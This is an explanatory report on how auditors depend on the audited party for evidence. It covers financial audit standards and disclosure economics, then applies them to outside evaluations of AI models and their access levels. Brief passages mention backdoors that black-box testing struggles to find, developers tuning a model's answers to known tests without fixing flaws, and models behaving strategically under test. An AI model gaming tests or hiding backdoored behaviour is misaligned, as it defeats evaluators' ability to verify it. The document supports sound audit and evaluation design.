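# How external audits depend on information from the audited party

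## What an auditor needs from the party being audited

In an external audit, someone outside an organisation examines its claims, systems or conduct and states a conclusion. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether the financial statements present the company's position fairly. Outsiders also audit government departments, factories and hospitals, and a few have recently begun to examine artificial intelligence (AI) models and the companies that build them.

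The audited party almost always holds most of the evidence, because it keeps the records, runs the systems and employs the people who know what happened. The auditor starts out knowing far less, which economists call information asymmetry, and narrows the gap mostly with material the audited party provides. If that material is late, incomplete or inaccurate, the audit takes longer or its conclusion is weaker.

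Financial auditors have the most detailed rules for working while dependent on the audited party for information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national regulators adopt, often with additions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies.

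### One audit, from request list to signature

A hypothetical furniture wholesaler, whose financial year ends on 31 December, hires an audit firm. In the terms of engagement, its management agrees to provide all relevant information and access. In many countries the law also gives the auditor a right to information. In the autumn the auditor sends a request list, which typically covers the general ledger, bank statements, loan and lease agreements, board minutes, and lists of customers who owe the company money and suppliers it owes. The wholesaler supplies every item.

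The auditor next talks to staff, who explain how an order turns into an invoice and who can approve a payment. The auditor uses these explanations to work out where an error or fraud is most likely and to plan the audit, so the plan can miss whatever staff leave out. For example, if nobody mentions a second warehouse, the auditor probably won't plan to visit it.

The auditor then runs tests, using procedures described in *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's US standard on audit evidence. Nearly all of them require the wholesaler's help. The wholesaler supplies invoices and contracts to inspect, figures to recalculate, and people to answer questions. It also lets the auditor watch the year-end stock count in the warehouse, though the PCAOB points out that people may work differently when someone is watching. Confirmation depends least on the wholesaler, because the auditor writes directly to a customer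 or a bank and receives the reply directly. Even then, the names and addresses usually come from the wholesaler's list, and management can try to stop the letters from being sent.

Testing raises questions that lead the auditor to request more information from the wholesaler. At the end of the audit, the wholesaler's management signs a representation letter, which contains written statements to the auditor about the accounts and the information management has provided. Under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580 (October 2009)*, a standard from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the auditor cannot date the report earlier than this letter, and so needs it from the wholesaler before signing.

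### Late, incomplete or inaccurate

Information is timely if it arrives while the auditor can still use it. Suppose the wholesaler counts its stock on 31 December but doesn't tell the auditor about the count until 2 January. The count sheets are correct and cover every shelf, but the auditor has missed the chance to watch. A similar problem arises when a company overwrites computer records on a schedule. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), the British edition of the international standard on audit evidence, states that the auditor may have to ask the company to keep certain files, or run the tests while the files still exist.

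Information is complete if the auditor has received everything relevant. A wholesaler might deliver its list of the year's payments on the agreed day, with every amount right, but leave out the payments from one bank account. The auditor could then check sixty payments from the list, find that each was properly authorised, and still learn nothing about the missing account.

Accuracy is whether the information is true. An auditor can check revenue by multiplying the number of units sold by the standard price. If the unit counts are complete and arrive on time but the price list is out of date, the check gives the wrong answer.

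Gaps are probably the hardest of these faults for an outsider to notice, because the items on a list don't show what was left off. ISA 500 illustrates this with a company's debts to suppliers. An auditor can check whether the company has overstated them by going through the recorded debts one by one, but that doesn't work for understatement. For that, the auditor has to start with payments made after the year end, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements or delivery records that match no invoice, and then look for each debt in the ledger. A test for completeness needs a starting point outside the list being tested, and the auditor has to get that from someone too.

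### How the standards rank evidence

ISA 500 and AS 1105 both require an auditor to obtain evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. More evidence does not make up for poor quality, so an auditor gains little by collecting another hundred internal memos of doubtful origin.

The two standards give nearly the same rules of thumb for judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else. Internal records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them, and originals are more reliable than copies. ISA 500 also treats documents as more reliable than spoken answers.

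The wholesaler's managers usually want the accounts to look good, and they control the books. A bank's reply sent straight to the auditor ranks highest because the bank has much less at stake and nobody at the wholesaler can alter the reply. A bank statement that the wholesaler forwards still comes from an independent source, but the wholesaler could have changed it. The PCAOB added a paragraph to AS 1105 that covers this case for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). When a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must find out where it came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed it, or test the company's controls over receiving and processing it.

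The ranking has exceptions. An outside source may not know the facts, which the FRC gives as a reason to treat the rules of thumb with care.

Most evidence still comes from the company's own records, because nobody else has records as detailed. Both standards require the auditor to look for evidence that those records are accurate and complete, by testing either the records or the controls over them, and to judge whether they are detailed enough for the purpose. Any conclusion about how the wholesaler authorises payments depends on a complete list of payments, so testing the sixty chosen items carefully cannot make up for the missing bank account.

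The audited party's answers to an auditor's questions are weak evidence. Under ISA 500, an answer may reveal a misstatement but ordinarily cannot establish on its own that there is none. The representation letter, in which management confirms that it has given the auditor all relevant information and access, has the same weakness, because managers who have hidden a contract can also sign a letter denying it. Under the FRC edition of ISA 580, written representations are not sufficient evidence by themselves about anything they cover, and IAASA, the Irish regulator, kept the same wording in *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022).

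Auditors must still obtain the letter. The FRC explains that an auditor cannot conclude from other evidence alone that management has handed everything over, so the auditor has to ask. A written request may also make managers think harder about the answer, and a refusal is itself evidence. If management will not sign the letter's core statements, or the auditor doubts management's integrity enough to distrust them, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

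ISA 500 is under revision. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable, with comments due by 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final text.

### When the evidence does not come

A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps an auditor from obtaining evidence needed to support a conclusion. Some limitations arise without anyone imposing them, and the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* includes the examples of destroyed accounting records and an auditor appointed too late to watch the stock count. Management imposes others, for instance by forbidding the auditor to write to customers. A blocked procedure does not count as a scope limitation if the auditor can get adequate evidence another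 way.

If management limits the audit in a way that threatens the opinion, the auditor first asks management to lift the limit. If management refuses, the auditor raises the matter with the board, or whoever else oversees management, and looks for alternative procedures. If those fail too, the outcome depends on whether an error the audit could have missed would be material, meaning big enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, and whether it would also be pervasive, meaning that it spreads beyond particular items or affects a substantial part of the accounts.

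If the possible error is material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that matter. If the error could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit or, if that is impracticable, issues a disclaimer of opinion, which states that there was too little evidence to give any opinion. The auditor must give the reasons in the report, which then opens by stating that the company engaged the firm to audit the accounts, rather than that the firm audited them.

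Someone who reads a disclaimer learns only that the auditor could not tell whether the accounts are fair. In an adverse opinion, the auditor has the evidence and concludes that the accounts are seriously wrong. In an unqualified opinion, the ordinary clean result, the auditor concludes under the PCAOB's *AS 3101* that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a US auditing standard, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. When evidence does not exist yet, such as the outcome of a pending lawsuit, the auditor may still give an unqualified opinion if the available evidence supports management's account of the matter. But if the evidence exists, or once did, and the auditor cannot get it because of a restriction or the company's policy on keeping records, a qualified opinion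 or a disclaimer is appropriate.

### Four kinds of access to an AI system

In AI, the audited party is the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power went into training), from evaluation, which measures or analyses a model or the organisation that runs it. An audit, as they define it, includes both and depends on deep access to non-public information. Much outside work is narrower and only tests a model. An outside body that does any of this work is an evaluator, even if the work isn't called an audit. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who grant non-public access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that standards for the work are only beginning to form.

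The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend heavily on the access the developer gives. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Given an input, a language model computes intermediate values, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for levels of access from software testing and adds a fourth, outside-the-box access, for everything around the model.

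| Access | What the evaluator can do | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Does the model do this when someone prompts it that way? |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as output probabilities | How likely is this output, even if it is rare? |
| White-box | Inspect weights and activations, and retrain the model | Could an attack or further training bring this behaviour out, and what inside the model produces it? |
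| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, source code, logs and internal documents, and question staff | How did the developer build and test the model, and what did it find? |

Black-box testing can prove that a failure exists with a single bad output, but it cannot prove that there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. ISA 500 treats answers to an auditor's questions similarly: they may reveal a misstatement, but on their own they are ordinarily not enough to show that there is none. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, the auditor can repeat it at will, and the outputs reflect how the system behaves in practice. That last point holds only if the developer gives the evaluator the version and settings that users will get.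 Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Black-box access also comes in different forms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in it access to a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the option to turn off the model's input and output filters. Without these, an evaluator who sees a refusal may not know whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard prevented it from answering.

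Grey-box access mostly helps auditors measure more precisely. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester would have to sample tens of thousands of outputs to see it a few times. An evaluator with grey-box access can calculate the rate directly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token of the answer.

With white-box access, an evaluator can search for failures systematically using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. The evaluator can also retrain the model on a few examples, which can bring back abilities the developer had trained it to suppress. Casper and colleagues describe a model that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but an evaluator with access to the model's activations can check whether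 they represent the user's politics. Finding no trace of them there is much stronger evidence that the model will not pander. Experiments have begun to measure how much such access adds. Methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect, so neither the developer nor the evaluator can answer some questions about a model well at any level of access, because the evidence, in the terms of AS 3105, does not exist yet.

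Researchers define these levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues include it only at near-white-box access and above. A report is therefore more useful if it lists what the evaluator could do, because readers can't be sure of this from the label alone.

Deep access to a model and outside-the-box access, such as access to its training data, cannot replace each other. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the data. According to Charnock and colleagues, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) can be very hard to find by black-box testing, even for someone who has the full training data.

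Time matters here, as it did with the stock count. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less with the model before release, whereas the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a short period, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

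A query that the evaluator runs is good evidence under the auditing standards' ranking, because the evaluator obtains the result directly. Training logs and internal test results are the developer's own records, so someone needs to test whether they are accurate and complete. The wholesaler's auditor could check with the bank, but often no independent party holds a second copy of a developer's internal test results. Charnock and colleagues describe developers at the low end of disclosure answering questions about their internal tests with yes-or-no attestations, which are formal statements that something is true. An attestation serves the same purpose as management's representation letter, and under ISA 580 an auditor could not base a conclusion on that letter alone.

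## What theory predicts when the audited party controls the evidence

A developer that could show an evaluator its test results but answers only yes or no is choosing how much to disclose. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since about 1980, mostly for sellers and buyers or companies and investors. In the basic models, one side holds evidence that it can show or withhold but cannot fake. The other side knows this and draws conclusions from what it isn't shown.

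Some of these models predict that the informed side will disclose everything even if no law requires it. Others predict that it will successfully hide its worst results. The prediction depends a lot on whether the other side knows what evidence exists.

### Why silence can lead to full disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, they know the seller knows the number, and anyone can count the apples after the sale. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, buyers should conclude the box is empty.

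The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose five AI developers run the same safety test and score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, where higher is safer. An evaluator knows that all five ran the test and can check any score sheet it receives, but doesn't know who got which score. If a developer discloses its score, the evaluator uses that score as its rating. It rates each silent developer at the average score of the silent group. Every developer wants the highest rating it can get.

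Suppose five developers have scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and an evaluator rates each silent developer at the average score of the silent group. If all five stay silent, each gets a rating of 50. The developers with 75 and 100 disclose because their scores are higher than that. The remaining three average 25, so the developer with 50 discloses too. The average then falls to 12.5, and the developer with 25 discloses. Only the developer with 0 stays silent, so the evaluator can work out its score.

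Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. He proved that the buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than to disclose everything, a result economists call unravelling.

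Grossman's version requires that statements cost nothing to make or to check, so it applies only to precise claims. In his example, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has defined "best" precisely enough for anyone to check the claim. Likewise, an evaluator could check a developer's claim that its monitoring system caught 37 of 40 planted attacks, but not a claim that the system is robust.

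Milgrom points out that his model also makes a stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." In a financial audit, management makes roughly that statement in its representation letter, but the auditor cannot rely on the letter alone.

### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia replied to the unravelling argument by adding a cost of disclosure, which a company pays whatever the evidence shows. Suppose disclosing costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 30 rating points. The developer with 100 still discloses, because it gets 70 instead of 50. The silent group's average drops to 37.5, so the developer with 75 also discloses and gets 45. The remaining three average 25. The developer with 50 would get only 20 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The evaluator rates all three at 25, so silence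 no longer identifies the worst developer.

AI developers face costs of this kind. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss arrangements that give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. They list the risk to the developer's intellectual property, the staff time an assessment takes, and the reputational or legal trouble that could follow if evaluators uncover improprieties. The first two fit Verrecchia's model, because a developer bears them even if its results are excellent. The third arises only if the evidence is bad, which a sceptical evaluator would already suspect when a developer refuses access.

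More developers disclose when disclosure costs less. At a cost of 10 points instead of 30, every developer in the example except the one with 0 would disclose. So if the risk to trade secrets is the real obstacle, secure working arrangements should help a lot. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators and limiting what they can take offsite.

### When the auditor cannot tell whether the evidence exists

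Managers withhold some information that would not harm the company's business if it came out. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. One drops the assumption that outsiders know the company has information. A company with bad results can then pretend to have no information, and a company that really has none cannot prove it.

Suppose five developers that never ran the safety test join the five that did. The evaluator expects an untested model to be average, so it counts each of these as a 50. At first all ten are silent and are rated 50, so the developers that scored 75 and 100 disclose. The other eight average about 41, so the developer that scored 50 discloses too. The remaining seven, which are the five untested developers and the two that scored 0 and 25, average about 39, so neither low scorer would gain by disclosing. The developer that scored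 0 is therefore rated about 39, whereas under full unravelling it would have been rated 0.

Later papers found the same pattern in other settings. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether managers lack information or are hiding bad news, and the result is partial disclosure. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several such models, including one by Shin in which the evidence is a set of favourable and unfavourable signals and the sender can show any subset. Similarly, a developer with 1,000 incident records can supply 980 of them, and the evaluator may have no way to know that any are missing.

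Dye's assumption probably fits a developer's internal records better than Verrecchia's does. Outsiders often don't know how many tests a developer ran, how many versions of a model it tested, or how many incidents its staff recorded, and no document can prove that there were no others. When a developer withholds something the evaluator knows about, such as the design of its monitoring system, the cost of disclosure is a more likely explanation. Secure access addresses that cost, but an evaluator working on the developer's premises may still not know about a test that nobody mentions.

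The evaluator would benefit from knowing what evidence exists, even without seeing its contents. Dye's later model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* showed that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a company has information. In the example with ten developers, suppose the evaluator has a 60% chance of finding out whether a silent developer ran the test, perhaps from an index that lists test runs but not scores. The developer that scored 25 can then expect a rating of only about 23 if it stays silent, so it discloses its score.

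An explained refusal is much more useful to an evaluator than no answer. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer deny a request only for a specific reason and tell the evaluator the reason. The evaluator then knows that the item exists and can judge whether a developer with good results would have the same reason to refuse.

Grossman considered another remedy for cases where checking a claim costs too much. The seller can offer a warranty on something both sides can observe later, such as whether a car breaks down. Buyers conclude that a seller who refuses a full warranty is trying to mislead them. A developer could similarly agree to pay a penalty if an undisclosed incident came to light. How well that would work depends on how often such incidents are discovered.

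### Inspecting only some reports

In the models above, the evaluator sees only what the developer decides to show. An auditor can also investigate, at some expense. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when verification is worth the expense. In one version of the model, a firm raises money from an investor for a project, and only the firm learns how much the project earned. The firm can pay to verify the exact figure for the investor. The two sides agree in advance which outcomes call for verification and how much the firm pays the investor in each case.

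If nobody verifies the outcome, the payment must be fixed, because otherwise the firm would report whichever outcome cost it least. A firm that wants to pay less than the fixed amount must therefore submit to verification. Townsend showed, under some further assumptions, that the best contract of this kind requires verification only when earnings fall below a cut-off. An ordinary loan works like this, since the lender doesn't need to inspect the firm's earnings while the firm keeps paying. So does insurance with a deductible, where the insurer investigates only when a customer files a claim.

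In Townsend's model, the investor inspects low reported returns because a firm gains by faking them. An AI developer, by contrast, usually gains by reporting few incidents and good test results. By the same logic, an evaluator should spend most of its effort checking the reassuring reports, and less on the failures that the developer volunteered.

The auditor doesn't have to inspect every suspicious report either. Suppose the firm earns 200 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, and owes the investor 100 after a good year and 40 after a bad one. Reporting a good year as bad saves the firm 60 if nobody checks. If an audit exposes the lie, the firm loses all 200, which is 100 more than it owed. If the investor audits at least 37.5% of bad-year reports at random, a firm that cares only about its average gain has no reason to lie, because at 37.5% the expected gain from lying (0.625 × 60) equals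 the expected loss (0.375 × 100). Townsend proved that random audits can do better than the fixed rule, and considered this a major criticism of his own main result.

The saving depends on the penalty. If the firm lost only 20 by being caught, the investor would have to audit at least 75% of the bad years. An evaluator that can do little more than publish an unfavourable report is probably closer to this case.

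### Why a larger sample cannot repair a short list

In Townsend's model, one verification reveals the whole truth, but an evaluator that opens an incident record learns only about that incident and usually has time to open only some of the records.

Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. He found an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) where the salesman always reports the most favourable facts. The buyer allows for this by assuming that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one. An evaluator with time for 150 records out of 1,000 would do better to choose them at random than to let the audited party choose them.

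Suppose the developer supplies all 1,000 records, and 20 of them describe serious incidents. The evaluator misses every serious incident only if all 20 are among the 850 records it doesn't read. The chance of this is 850/1000 × 849/999 × … × 831/981, with one factor for each serious record, or about 4%. Finding nothing serious is therefore fairly good evidence that serious incidents are rare.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 serious records are missing from the list. The evaluator receives 985 records, of which 5 are serious, and again reads 150. The chance of seeing no serious record is about 44%. To bring that back down to 4%, the evaluator would have to read about 470 records. If all 20 are missing, the evaluator will find none even if it reads all 980 remaining records.

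The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample differs from the list it came from, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, including records missing from the list or a test unsuited to its purpose, and it can remain even when an auditor checks every item on the list.

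Omissions also distort estimates. Under AS 2315, an auditor projects the misstatement found in a sample to the whole list, so $3,000 of overstatement in one-twentieth of the items becomes $60,000. An evaluator that scaled up a sample from the full set of incident records in the same way would estimate 20 serious incidents on average. If 15 of those incidents were missing from the records, it would estimate 5 on average, and a larger sample would only increase its confidence in that wrong estimate.

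A second source works much better than a larger sample. Suppose the evaluator can get a separate record that covers all 20 serious incidents, such as the alerts that the monitoring system sent to staff. It picks three incidents at random from that record and looks for them on the developer's list. If 15 are missing from the list, the chance of finding all three is below 1%. Financial auditors search for unrecorded debts in the same way. The check fails if whoever removed incidents from the list also removed the matching alerts.

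AS 2315 also has a rule for sampled items that the auditor cannot examine, for example because the documents are missing. The auditor can leave these items if the conclusion would stay the same even if all of them were wrong. Otherwise, the auditor should look for other evidence. In either case, the auditor must ask whether the reason the documents are unavailable casts doubt on management's integrity. This rule applies Milgrom's scepticism to auditing, and like his model, it requires the auditor to know that something is missing. If staff number incident records in sequence, the auditor can tell from a gap in the numbers that a record is missing.

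### A late report or a thinner one

When evidence arrives late, an evaluator faces a different choice. Suppose it has a window of 20 working days before a developer releases a model, and its tests take 14 days and require the developer's logs. If the logs arrive at the start, the evaluator has six days to spare. If they arrive at the end of day 6, it can still finish on time, but each further day of delay makes the tests end another day past the window. If the logs arrive at the end of day 10, the tests run until day 24, so the evaluator can either deliver the report four days late or drop four days of tests and deliver it on day 20.

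The loss is smaller if the evaluator can start some of the work without the logs. If four of the 14 days of tests don't need them, the evaluator can do those first and lose nothing. Advance notice of what will be late is therefore useful, because it lets the evaluator rearrange its work.

If the evaluator drops the tests, its conclusion is weaker. Suppose it planned to read the 150 incident records in 14 days but gets through only 107 in 10 days. The table gives the chance that it reads no serious record.

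| What the developer supplies | 150 records, 14 days | 107 records, 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 records, 20 of them serious | 4% | 10% |
| 985 records, 5 of them serious | 44% | 56% |
| 980 records, none of them serious | 100% | 100% |

When the list is complete, the delay more than doubles the chance of missing everything. It does less damage than the missing records, and readers can see it more easily if the evaluator reports how many records it read.

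A late report still covers the full set of tests, but it may arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. If the developer will release the model on day 20 whether or not the report is finished, sending the logs late does it little harm and may even spare it an unwelcome finding. If the release has to wait for the report, each day of delay is a day of lost sales, so the developer has a good reason to send the logs early.

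An evaluator usually can't tell whether late logs are a sign of stalling or of a slow security review. This is Dye's problem with delay instead of silence. *Not Only What But also When* extends his model to two periods and two pieces of information, using the example of a drug company that has trial results and no duty to publish them promptly. A manager deciding whether to release one result must consider that another may arrive later. In an audit, a developer that expects a better test result next week has a motive to hold back this week's.

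### What the models leave out

Most of these models take the evidence as given. In Dye's model, chance determines whether a company has any information. But a developer decides which tests to run and which incidents its staff write up, and no disclosure rule can reveal evidence that nobody recorded.

These models also treat the audited party as a single person who knows about every record it holds. A real developer might leave 15 incidents off a list because two teams keep separate logs. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for deliberate omission, but a penalty does little to get records disclosed when the people preparing the list don't know about them.

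Developers and evaluators usually deal with each other more than once. Grossman assumed that seller and buyer would never meet again, to make the case for hiding as strong as possible. A developer that returns with a new model every few months should therefore have more reason to be open than his seller does. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next invitation has a reason to be lenient. Townsend's model leaves out this incentive because it has no independent auditors and assumes that verification reveals the truth at a known cost. Tests of AI models are much less conclusive.

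Economists wrote most of this theory with other industries in mind. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends applying existing work on monitoring and testing to AI evaluations, but predicts that AI will differ in some ways that deserve separate study. One likely difference is that the model under test may itself behave strategically, unlike the records or goods inspected in other industries.

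Researchers have begun to model AI audits specifically. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained AI model. The company running the AI model chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice first. The paper assumes that the auditor already knows a key characteristic of the AI model and what share of the data the company has to remove. It justifies this assumption by pointing to model registries under the European Union's AI Act and investigative powers under its data protection law. If these sources don't supply that information, the auditor has to ask the company for it.

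## Statistical studies of late information and late audit reports

If an auditor receives evidence late, the report is likely to be either late or less thorough. Researchers have mostly studied late reports because lateness is easy to measure. A listed company normally publishes the date its financial year ended and the date its auditor signed the report, and the number of days between them is the audit report lag. Companies don't publish the date they gave the auditor the ledger, so most studies have to infer from other data whether information was late.

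### What goes with a long lag

A typical study collects the lag for hundreds or thousands of audits and fits a regression, an equation that divides the differences in lag among several explanations:

lag = a + b₁ × size + b₂ × complexity + b₃ × loss + b₄ × modified opinion + … + error

Here "loss" is 1 if the company lost money that year and 0 if it didn't, and a modified opinion is any opinion other than a clean one. If b₃ is 10, a loss-making company's report came 10 days later, on average, than that of a profitable company that matched it on everything else in the equation. The equation can mislead if it leaves something out. For example, companies that lose money may also cut their finance staff and hand over documents late, and that delay would then account for some of the 10 days.

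Knechel and Payne (2001), in *Research Summary 17*, had unusually detailed data from 226 audits by one international accounting firm. They allowed for the client's size, its risk and whether it raised money publicly or privately. The lag was longer when the audit took more hours than predicted, and shorter when managers and partners did more of the work. It was also shorter when the firm did consulting for the client, and longer when the firm handled the client's tax affairs, perhaps because clients with complicated tax questions needed more work after the year end. Their summary gives the direction of each effect but not its size in days.

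The overrun in hours is the closest of these findings to a sign of problems with the client's information, since a muddled ledger takes longer to check. But an inexperienced team or an unexpected merger also adds hours, and late documents may not add any, because the team can work for another client while it waits. Overruns are therefore probably a better sign of inaccurate or disorganised information than of late information.

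Two meta-analyses, *The determinants of audit report lag* (Durand, 2019) and *Determinants of audit report lag* (Habib, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2019), pooled the results of earlier studies. Both found longer lags at more complex companies and in audits that ended in a modified opinion, and shorter lags when the auditor had served the client for longer or also sold it other services. Durand also found shorter lags at larger companies and at those with good earnings news. Habib and colleagues found shorter lags at clients of the four biggest accounting firms and at companies with a financial expert on the audit committee (the part of the board that deals with the auditor).

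Habib and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with clear results are more likely to be published. The pooled effects may therefore look stronger or more consistent than they are.

The link between modified opinions and long reporting lags bears most directly on missing information. Missing evidence could cause both, because the auditor has to look for alternative evidence before modifying the opinion. But an auditor who has all the evidence and disagrees with management about its meaning may also argue for weeks and then issue a qualified opinion. Khoufi and Khoufi (2018), in *An empirical examination of the determinants of audit report delay in France*, found the same link among French listed companies from 2010 to 2014, but their data can't separate the two explanations either.

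Results for other factors vary from country to country. In a study of 1,191 company-years in Saudi Arabia between 2006 and 2021, Alhadadi (2024) found longer delays with larger audit firms, the opposite of the pooled result. Delays were also longer where the audit committee met more often, probably because committees meet more when an audit is going badly.

Internal controls, the checks a company runs on its own records, bear more directly on the quality of the information an auditor receives. In *An Empirical Examination of the Determinants of Audit Report Delay in Libya*, Eghliaow (2013) surveyed auditors from the state audit institute and private firms. The average delay on the Libyan stock market was 170 days between 2008 and 2010. The auditors linked poorer controls to longer delays. However, the survey measured opinion, and the same auditors expected larger companies to have longer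 delays, whereas Durand's pooled data suggest shorter ones.

### Causes that auditors name

Eghliaow asked about eight possible causes of delay, but not late documents. Public auditors have cited late documents as a cause. In August 2026 Fiji's Auditor-General blamed part of a backlog in municipal audits on councils that were slow to comment on findings and return signed accounts, according to the Fiji Sun's *Audit exposes financial reporting failures across municipal councils* (2026). Twelve councils had also not yet submitted 44 sets of draft accounts. Of the 19 sets the Auditor-General audited, 10 received a disclaimer of opinion and none received a clean opinion. One council, Rakiraki, submitted its accounts on time two years running but still got a qualified opinion, because the auditors could not verify its income from market fees, car parks and public toilets.

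In Scotland, Clackmannanshire Council has produced its draft accounts late for five years in a row. Its auditor signed off the 2023/24 accounts nearly two years after the legal deadline, according to Audit Scotland's *Collective leadership needed to tackle significant audit delays at Clackmannanshire Council*. The Accounts Commission, which oversees Scottish council audits, expects the next two years' accounts to be late as well unless both the council's leaders and the external auditors act.

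Auditors have an interest in blaming their clients for late reports, so evidence from someone who did not do the audits is worth more. *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, draws on the views of both councils' finance directors and audit firms. It found that councils and audit firms both had too few qualified staff. Other work had pulled council staff away from preparing accounts and working papers, the schedules and documents that support each figure. Tougher regulation had increased the work in each audit, and high staff turnover had weakened the audit firms.

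### Why the lag is a poor measure of late information

Audit report lag is counted from the year end to the date the auditor signs, so it includes any time the auditor spends waiting for documents. Take two companies whose year ends on 31 December and whose auditors both sign on 31 March, a lag of 90 days. The first company delivered everything on day 30, and its auditor took another 60 days. The second didn't deliver everything until day 60, but its auditor finished in 30 days. In a regression on lag, the two audits count as equally slow, although the second company delivered its documents 30 days later.

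An audit report can be very late even when the client submits its accounts on time. The City of Cape Town submitted its 2024-25 accounts by the legal deadline at the end of August, and South Africa's Auditor-General had until 30 November to report. By late February 2026, more than 230 days after the year end, she had not signed the report. In a letter to the city, her office attributed the delay to formal disputes that the city had lodged over the audit, according to Daily Maverick's *Cape Town, Joburg and Ekurhuleni locked in dispute with AG* (2026). Cape Town was the only large South African metropolitan council with a clean opinion the year before.

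The lag can also be short because the audit was incomplete. If a company leaves a bank account off its list and nobody notices, the auditor has less to check and may finish early. An auditor can also meet a deadline by dropping tests.

To isolate the effect of late information, a researcher would need the audit firm's log of every request, showing when each item was due, when it arrived and whether it was usable. Comparing several years of audits of the same client would control for lasting differences between companies, such as complexity. Changes at the client could still distort the results. For example, a new accounting system can delay the documents and also make the audit harder.

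A randomised experiment would deal with that. An audit firm could choose half its clients at random and send them an earlier request list and weekly reminders. Suppose these clients delivered their documents 10 days earlier than the others, on average, and their reports came out 6 days earlier. Each day of delay in the documents would then delay the report by about 0.6 days, as long as the reminders affected the report only by speeding up the documents. The researcher would also need to record how many of the planned tests the auditor completed, because a report can also come out earlier when the auditor does less testing. None of the studies above reports such an experiment.

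### The English local audit backlog

The financial year of local public bodies in England, which include councils, police forces and fire services, ends on 31 March. For 2015-16, auditors delivered 97% of opinions by the deadline for publishing the accounts. The share fell to 57% for 2018-19, after the government had made the deadline two months earlier, and to 45% for 2019-20, even though auditors had four extra months because of the pandemic. The National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England* reports a share of 9% for 2020-21 and 12% for 2021-22. The share fell to 1% for 2022-23.

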